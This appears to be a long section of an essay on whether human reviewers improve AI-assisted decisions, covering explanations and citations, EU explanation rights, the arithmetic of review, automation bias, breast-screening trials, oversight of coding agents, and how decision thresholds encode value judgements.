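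Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so their result shows how persuasive a one-sided case can be. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on 125 people with a high-school education. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong.

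People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 74% of the correct ones and 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% and 47%, which is better on both counts than the group who saw only the answers. But each group had only 25 people, and the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

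A fourth group read the AI's full reasoning and accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call such reasoning persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favourable to it, because this group accepted more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones.

Experts may make better use of written reasoning than people who could not solve the problem themselves. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Their accuracy was 7.2% higher when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was also 9.7% higher than when the model compared several possible diagnoses, so comparing alternatives did not help here, though it may have helped Palod's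 participants. A radiologist can verify each step against the image. But deferring more to a good model would also raise accuracy, so measuring how much of the gain came from better checking requires looking at the cases where the model was wrong.

A model's long reasoning is tiring to check. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was repetitive and poorly organised, and they struggled to connect its conclusions to its premises. Readers may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning contained errors.

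### Citations, code and legal arguments

Fok and Weld's rule suggests that a citation should help more than an explanation, because the reader can open the source and look. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this. When the model gave only its answer, people agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. They agreed with more of the wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The other participants' figures, or rather the same participants' figures with other kinds of response, were as follows:

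| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone improved both rates, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit for wrong answers. Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, perhaps because they opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation did this, as the rule predicts.

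People seem to check even less in ordinary use. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references, yet most were satisfied with the answers. Many academics also skip careful checks. Of 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), 77% said they did not check references thoroughly. The sources in Kim's experiment were real and relevant, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one. A reader who never opens the source won't find out.

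Program code often comes with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. People can run these tests in seconds. A passed test proves only that the code handled that input, so it is weaker evidence than a maze route without a fault, which proves that the exit is right. A failed test shows that either the code or the test is wrong.

Suppose a model writes the hospital's booking software and a test that tries to book two patients on one scanner at 9:00. The software refuses the second booking and passes. Like the Lean proof about start times, this test doesn't cover bookings that overlap but start at different times. An error in how the model interpreted the task may appear in both the code and the tests. A reviewer can catch this by reading the tests and looking for missing cases. This is usually quicker than reading all the code, but the reviewer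 has to know what the hospital needs.

A lawyer can check parts of a legal argument, such as whether a cited case exists, whether the quotation is accurate and whether a later court has overruled the case. Whether the case applies to a client's situation is often a matter of judgement, and a good argument on one side doesn't settle it. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists' distinction between problems with a demonstrably correct answer and problems that call for judgement. For the second kind, no explanation can provide verification in their sense.

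The law-school questions in Bansal's experiment are simpler than real cases because each has one correct answer. Even so, showing people short written arguments for the AI's choice did not raise overall accuracy more than showing them its confidence score. The researchers could write a reasonable-sounding argument for every wrong option. An AI's draft ruling can also sound reasonable when it is wrong, so a judge would probably learn more from seeing the best argument for the other side as well.

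### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An applicant refused a loan needs to know enough about her own case to argue that the decision should change, but she doesn't need to measure the system's reliability. Suppose the lender tells her that its income cut-off is 34,000 and its records put her income at 32,000. If she earns 36,000, she can prove the mistake with a payslip. She can verify this explanation more easily than the lender's reviewer can, because it concerns facts about her.

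EU data protection law already gives people a right to such explanations. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in Austria in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) then interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

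The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy site. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The firm does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the firm believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the firm's interests against the customer's.

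The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, giving the real reason for the refusal. A plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal would lead the customer to dispute the wrong thing. A correct route through a maze, by contrast, is useful however the AI found it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that lenders use to assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The right was originally due to apply from 2 August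 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), but the EU has since amended the Act.

The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A customer can rely on the GDPR if a lender refuses them based on a score alone, or if the lender "draws strongly" on another firm's score, the test that the law firm Arthur Cox quotes from the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer considers the score with other evidence before deciding. The customer can ask what part the score played, so the lender cannot avoid explaining it by having a person make the decision.

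Neither right, as worded, entitles her to the system's error rate, and her own explanation would not show how many good borrowers the lender turns away. The explanation could still show that the system has the wrong aim. If the hospital in Obermeyer's study had told a patient that it ranked people by the expected cost of their care, she could have objected that cost is not the same as need, without knowing how accurately the system predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records of almost 50,000 people to show that the ranking put Black patients at a disadvantage.

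## Whether human reviewers improve decisions

The last premise of the argument from reliability is that a reviewer catches the remaining errors. Reviewers do catch errors, but they also overturn correct outputs, so review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct outputs. Accuracy after review is then

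a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Review adds (1 − a) × c correct answers and removes a × w, so accuracy rises only if

w / c < (1 − a) / a

The right-hand side is the number of errors for each correct output. The scan reader makes one error for every 19 correct readings, so a radiologist has 19 times as many chances to spoil a reading as to fix one. If she corrects half of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct readings, she fixes 25 readings and spoils 28 or 29. The hospital then ends the day with three or four more wrong readings than it would have had without a reviewer.

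The same radiologist would be a great help to a poor system and a hindrance to an excellent one:

| System's accuracy alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 | Errors created per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 24 | 87.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 28.5 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 5 | 29.7 | 96.5% |

If a system is right 99% of the time and she catches half its errors, she improves on it only if she overrides fewer than one in 200 of its correct readings. But her rates would probably change as the system improved, because people who learn that a system is nearly always right tend to overrule it less, which lowers both w and c. Review then has little effect, good or bad, but still takes 50 hours a day.

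These figures count every error equally, but no hospital would. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the system misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms. After the radiologist's review, with c at 50% and w at 3%, about 8 missed bleeds and 46 false alarms remain. Total errors rise, but the hospital still gains if it considers a missed bleed more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

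Review can also raise accuracy while harming patients. To save time, the hospital might ask the radiologist to check only the 130 scans that the system flags. If she correctly dismisses 35 of the 40 false alarms but also dismisses 9 of the 90 real bleeds, accuracy rises from 95% to 97.6%, but the number of missed bleeds rises from 10 to 19. Evaluations of human review therefore need to count false alarms and missed cases separately.

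### Experts, formulas and combinations

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as who would succeed in training or on parole, and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in at most 16% of the studies.

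Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A reviewer who knows a decisive fact that the system lacks can improve on it, provided she doesn't treat too many ordinary cases as exceptions.

Those studies compared experts with formulas, whereas a reviewer can see the system's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

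The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, and outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team had used the same design on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, so the combination did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in pictures, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

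Bainbridge had in mind systems that companies install because the systems decide better than the operator. People tended to make such systems perform worse, which is a problem for the argument from reliability.

Most of these experiments used older AI that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some of the numbers may be wrong. However, the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

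Both analyses set a demanding standard because they compare the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An experimenter learns which was better only after measuring both, so a hospital that has not yet tested the system on its own patients can't simply choose the better one. Results also differed greatly between experiments, which the averages don't show. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those studies may explain this. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance.

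### Judges who override an algorithm

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what a professional knows, so real decisions are a fairer test of whether reviewers spot "broken legs", the rare but decisive facts that an algorithm doesn't take into account. Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial, and in some American courts they first see an algorithm's recommendation. It is difficult to tell whether their overrides improve decisions because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

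In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to get around this problem and applied them to judges in one US city. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

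The average therefore hides a minority of judges whose overrides improve decisions. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of a few. A court could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record, but it would need many past decisions to identify them. An override may also serve an aim that the algorithm was not designed for. A judge who releases a single parent may agree that the risk is high but think that jail would do more harm. If the parent then missed a court date, a measure of predictive accuracy would count the release as a mistake.

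In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked untrained online participants to predict defendants' behaviour with an algorithm's help. The participants did worse than the algorithm even after seeing its prediction, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. Seeing its predictions also led them to raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for White ones. A reviewer can therefore correct an algorithm's errors, or wrongly override it, at different rates for different groups of people, and an overall figure would not show the difference.

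Recommendations also influence judges who do not override them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if they can point to a recommendation that supported it.

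Greater public scrutiny did not make judges use algorithmic advice better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual practice. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

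### Automation bias and fading skill

Judges may follow a recommendation because doing so protects them, but people also follow wrong advice when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI, and the experimenters had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

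| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were correct, radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally well, so a hospital that assessed its staff only on such cases would learn little about who could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist them, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A wrong rating does not always change a patient's treatment, so the harm would be smaller than these percentages suggest.

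Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors the longer they work with AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

That is a large fall for experienced specialists within a few months. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. Gaube and colleagues link such losses to less practice, letting the machine do the thinking, and a lack of feedback on one's own work. If the effect is real, a hospital that measures its reviewers' performance in the month it installs a system will overestimate how many errors they catch a year later.

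### One reader instead of two

Swedish researchers have tested reducing human review in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images the AI scored as high-risk, and one read the rest.

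*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group had only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in this group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

Researchers have to wait and count interval cancers to measure how many cancers the single readers missed, because finding more cancers at screening does not show this. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the standard group (93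 cases).

The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that dropping most of the second readings did not make screening much worse.

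Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused trouble, so finding more is not purely a benefit. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, the kind that can spread.

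The trial probably worked because it used the AI to decide which images were worth a second opinion. A second radiologist who reads thousands of low-risk images will find very few cancers that the first one missed, but could raise a false alarm on any of the images. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that a hospital could do without radiologists. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection was 4% higher when AI replaced one of two radiologists and 2% lower when AI was the only reader, with a margin of error from 7% lower to 4% higher. However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images with a high AI score still went to a conference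 of radiologists, so the AI replaced only the initial readers.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

A reviewer reading a mammogram answers one question about one image, whereas an AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, and its errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the task. It will complete 82% of tasks successfully. A reviewer who must approve every step, and who catches half of the errors, raises this to 90% but is interrupted 20 times per task. If she loses concentration and catches only one error in ten, the same 20 interruptions raise the success rate from 82% to just 83%.

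In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise agents that write code. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They listed files the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. One developer found that redirecting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and begin again.

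The developers did most of their checking at the end and found it hard, because there was a lot of code and they understood it less well than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. Some did this despite the effort, including one developer who approved every line because the code had to fit into a larger system. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on, which seems a sensible way to save their attention for code that matters more.

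Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts:

- Developers read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Reading test results is often a good use of time, provided the tests cover what matters, which the test for the hospital's booking software did not. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because developers are least able to catch errors there, even if they read every line. One developer released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit".

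Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers helps catch random errors, but different models often get the same questions wrong, as Kelly and colleagues found with their exam.

These interviews describe what developers do but don't measure how many errors they catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were regular users who mostly gave agents small tasks. Less experienced users, or those whose agents work for longer, would probably find review harder. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about routine approval applies especially to them.

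### False assurance

If reviewers often fail to improve decisions, requiring human review may do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. The policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, and frontline staff may be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

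Public trust makes ineffective human review a bigger problem. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A patient who learns that a radiologist checks each scan may not ask how long the radiologist spends on it.

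Defenders of oversight attribute its failures to bad conditions and argue that it can succeed under better ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists what an overseer needs: enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues break these down further. Overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a way to intervene in the time available.

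The radiologist needs to understand bleeds and how the system tends to perform, including that it does poorly on blurred images. She also needs to learn what later happened to her patients, or she will not find out which of her overrides were mistakes. Twenty seconds a scan would be too little time, though three minutes may be enough. Finally, she needs the authority to change a report without first persuading a manager.

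Reviewers' motives matter, though they are easy to overlook because most reviewers mean well. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. In the maze experiments, people caught more errors when a correct answer earned them more money. But a strong motive is not enough, because the judges facing election were motivated to avoid blame, and this did not improve their predictions.

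Adding reviewers can also weaken their motivation. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel responsible. This matters for rules that require two reviewers. Two readings of a mammogram help because each radiologist gives an opinion, but two managers who sign the same form may each rely on the other.

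Green's objection and this reply are more compatible than they seem. Green still wanted algorithms to be supervised, but he proposed that a government agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. The conditions specify what the agency should put in place, but meeting them on paper is not evidence that reviewers catch errors. Laux made the same point about instructions, saying that a company can hand an employee two sheets of paper about bias and tick a box, but would have to test the employee to know whether the sheets helped.

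A hospital could run such a test by slipping scans with known answers into the normal queue. If it planted 100 wrong readings and the radiologist corrected half, it would know her correction rate to within about ten percentage points. Measuring how often she wrongly overrides correct readings takes a larger sample. By the rule of three, she would have to review about 600 correct readings without one wrong override to show that her rate was below 0.5%, roughly the rate needed with an excellent system. The test would probably overstate how many errors she catches in normal work, because planting errors makes them more common and people find common things more easily.

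### Measuring the system and the reviewer together

The review arithmetic so far assumes that a person sees every case. A hospital can do better if the system passes on only the cases it is likely to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing an AI agent together with its rule for calling in a person. Suppose the agent keeps a share s of the cases and is right in a share p of them, while the reviewer gets the right answer in a share h of the rest. Then

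reliability = s × p + (1 − s) × h

In the main example, each of the agent's decisions comes with a confidence score, and a person reviews every case that scores below a threshold. The buyer sets a target for reliability, then uses half of the test cases to find the threshold that meets it with the least human review. The buyer then tries that threshold on the other half and approves the arrangement only if the lower end of the margin of error for reliability still meets the target.

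Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested this on 16 systems with 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would see little difference. But to reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to pass only 29.6%.

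Sonnet 5 required less human review because its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The confidence scores from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took only five values, and only a threshold that sent every case to review met the requirement. Reliable confidence scores can therefore make a system more useful than a slightly more accurate one without them.

The weak point is the assumption that human reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received, which Chatrath and colleagues did not test. They calculated that this rate could fall to 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4 before each arrangement missed the target. They also note that the rate may vary with the threshold, because the cases an agent passes on may be harder than average.

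The review arithmetic gives a rough idea of whether 90% is realistic. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it was right in a little under half of the cases it passed to a reviewer. A reviewer who corrected half of its errors and changed 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones would be right in about 72% of those cases, just enough to meet the 76% target. To be right in 90% of them, she would have to correct about 84% of the errors. Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment did much worse than that, though on a different task.

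Even a perfect reviewer cannot correct errors in cases she never sees. Sonnet 5 kept the cases it was most confident about and was still wrong in about one in six of them. A hospital would want far better than 76% for most decisions about patients. When the target rose to 85%, with reviewers still right 90% of the time, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

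## Choices that data cannot settle

Chatrath and colleagues could calculate how much human review a hospital needs to reach 76% or 85% accuracy, but someone has to set the target first. That choice depends on how bad the hospital considers its errors to be, which test results can't determine. People would still have to make such choices however reliable the system became, so this role may last longer than checking outputs.

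### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model the difference between prediction and judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They treat recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and define judgement as the work of finding out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. For example, a bank will approve a card payment it knows is genuine and refuse one it knows is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing a genuine payment or approving a fraudulent one. The economists assume that only people can work this out, on the grounds that AI at the time could not infer people's preferences, except in simple experiments in closed settings.

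Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, applied the idea to war. They argued that making prediction easier raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on, so armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on people. This is a claim about supply and demand, and it could turn out false if machines learned to supply the judgement too.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which requires judgement. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to act as judges or psychiatrists even if they could, because such work requires an understanding that comes from living a human life.

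In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew the boundary differently. He called what present machines do "reckoning", and used "judgment" for thought that is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for doing so. In his view, people need judgement while making a prediction, not only afterwards. A radiologist needs it even to read a scan, because she has to keep in mind that the picture shows a patient and care whether her reading is true of that patient. Smith did not rule out that a machine might one day have judgement, but he thought existing methods would not produce it.

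The economists' version is the weakest claim, so it is the hardest to reject. Even someone who finds Weizenbaum sentimental and Smith obscure has to accept that a bank can't act on a 3% chance of fraud without some view of how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed fraud.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a breast screening programme has a model whose probabilities are perfectly accurate, so that of every 100 women it gives a 3% chance of cancer, three have it. The programme must decide whether to recall these women for further tests.

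Let F be the cost of a false alarm (a needless recall) and M the cost of a miss (a cancer left undetected), each measured against the right decision for that woman. If her probability of cancer is p, recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and sending her home has an expected cost of p × M. Recall is the better choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a screening programme judges a missed cancer to be 99 times as bad as a needless recall, its threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If another judges it to be 19 times as bad, its threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The first programme would therefore recall a woman with a 3% chance of cancer for tests and the second would not, even though both use the same model and have the same information about her.

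Among 1,000 women with a 3% chance of cancer, 30 have cancer and 970 do not. Sending them all home is as bad as 2,970 needless recalls if one missed cancer is as bad as 99 needless recalls, but only as bad as 570 if it is as bad as 19. Recalling them all causes 970 needless recalls in either case.

Research can inform the choice of how many false alarms to accept in screening for each cancer found. It can show how much a late diagnosis shortens lives, how long women recalled for more tests stay anxious, and how often a biopsy causes complications. Somebody still has to decide how much anxiety among healthy women is worth accepting to find one cancer earlier, and two people who have read the same studies may disagree.

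Often the exact ratio doesn't matter. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a liver scan on which a machine puts the chance of a malignant mass at about one in three. A biopsy is then the right choice if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which few people would deny. More accurate models also give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, where almost any ratio leads to the same decision. But even if we were certain of the facts, they would not determine whether to operate on the frail patient with a bleed who wants no more surgery.

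The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from the threshold. Acting above a threshold t means treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A programme that recalls women whose estimated risk of cancer is above 3% is treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless recall, even if nobody there has considered the ratio. Many software packages classify cases at 50% unless a programmer changes the setting, which gives the two errors equal weight. A hospital that kept this default would be treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, a view that probably none of its doctors holds. Even if the system had no human reviewers, its decisions would still depend on the ratio implied by its threshold.

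A programme has to recall some women and not others even if it does not state a ratio, so it cannot avoid the choice by heeding those who object to putting a value on a missed cancer. A better criticism is that the formula is applied to each woman separately. If the clinic can see only 50 women a week, an extra recall delays someone else's tests, so a false alarm does more harm as the queue grows.

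### Choosing which errors to equalise

A threshold sets the balance between false alarms and misses for everyone together. A further choice arises when these errors affect some groups more than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not. The tool's developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both findings could be true of the same tool.

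Let b be the base rate, the share of a group who are true cases. Let v be the share of flagged people who are true cases, and m the share of true cases that the tool misses. Then

false alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The identity follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share b × (1 − m) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, all among the share 1 − b who are not true cases. So if two groups have different base rates but the same v and m, their false alarm rates must differ.

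Suppose that in both groups 60% of flagged people are true cases and the tool misses 40% of true cases. Half of group A are true cases, compared with a quarter of group B:

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 250 |
| True cases flagged | 300 | 150 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 100 |
| Other people flagged | 200 of 500 | 100 of 750 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | about 13% |

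An innocent person in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. A court could lower group A's false alarm rate to 13% to match group B's while keeping 60% of group A's flags correct, but it would then miss 80% of the true cases in that group. It could instead let group B's false alarm rate rise to 40%, but then only a third of group B's flags would be correct, and judges would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

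The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool makes no mistakes. Better prediction therefore reduces it, though courts are far from predicting crime perfectly. The base rates may also be misleading if re-arrest is used to measure reoffending and the police arrest one group more readily.

In the remaining cases someone has to choose which equality to keep, and that choice seems to depend a good deal on how the flag is used. If it sends people to jail, those who would not have reoffended have a strong complaint about unequal false alarms. If it brings an offer of housing or treatment, a false alarm does little harm, and the people the tool misses have more to complain about. A court could not tell from the table which of these situations it was in.

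### One judgement for many cases

Data cannot make these choices, but a person doesn't have to look at each case. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as judgement that people have encoded in a machine's behaviour. A driverless car can act alone because its designers could describe what it should do in most situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, add that when people can define in advance what to do in which conditions, one judgement can cover many cases. This shifts authority towards the top of an organisation, because whoever sets the rule makes decisions that junior staff used to make.

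A screening programme could ask doctors, patients and the people who pay for it to agree on how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, publish that ratio and reconsider it every year. This would take serious human judgement, but nobody would have to look at individual mammograms. Case-by-case review could even undermine the agreed ratio. If one radiologist privately treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and a colleague treats it as 19 times as bad, whether a woman with a 3% chance of cancer is recalled depends on who is on duty.

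Moving judgement to the design stage also means that a bad choice affects everyone. A radiologist with poor judgement about when to flag a scan affects only their own patients, but a badly set threshold applies to every patient. The error may also be harder to notice because the decisions are all consistent with one another.

Patients also differ in what they want. A woman who dreads biopsies might reasonably prefer a 5% threshold to the programme's 1%, and the software could apply the threshold she chooses. This would bring human judgement back into the individual case, though the judgement would come from the patient rather than a reviewer.

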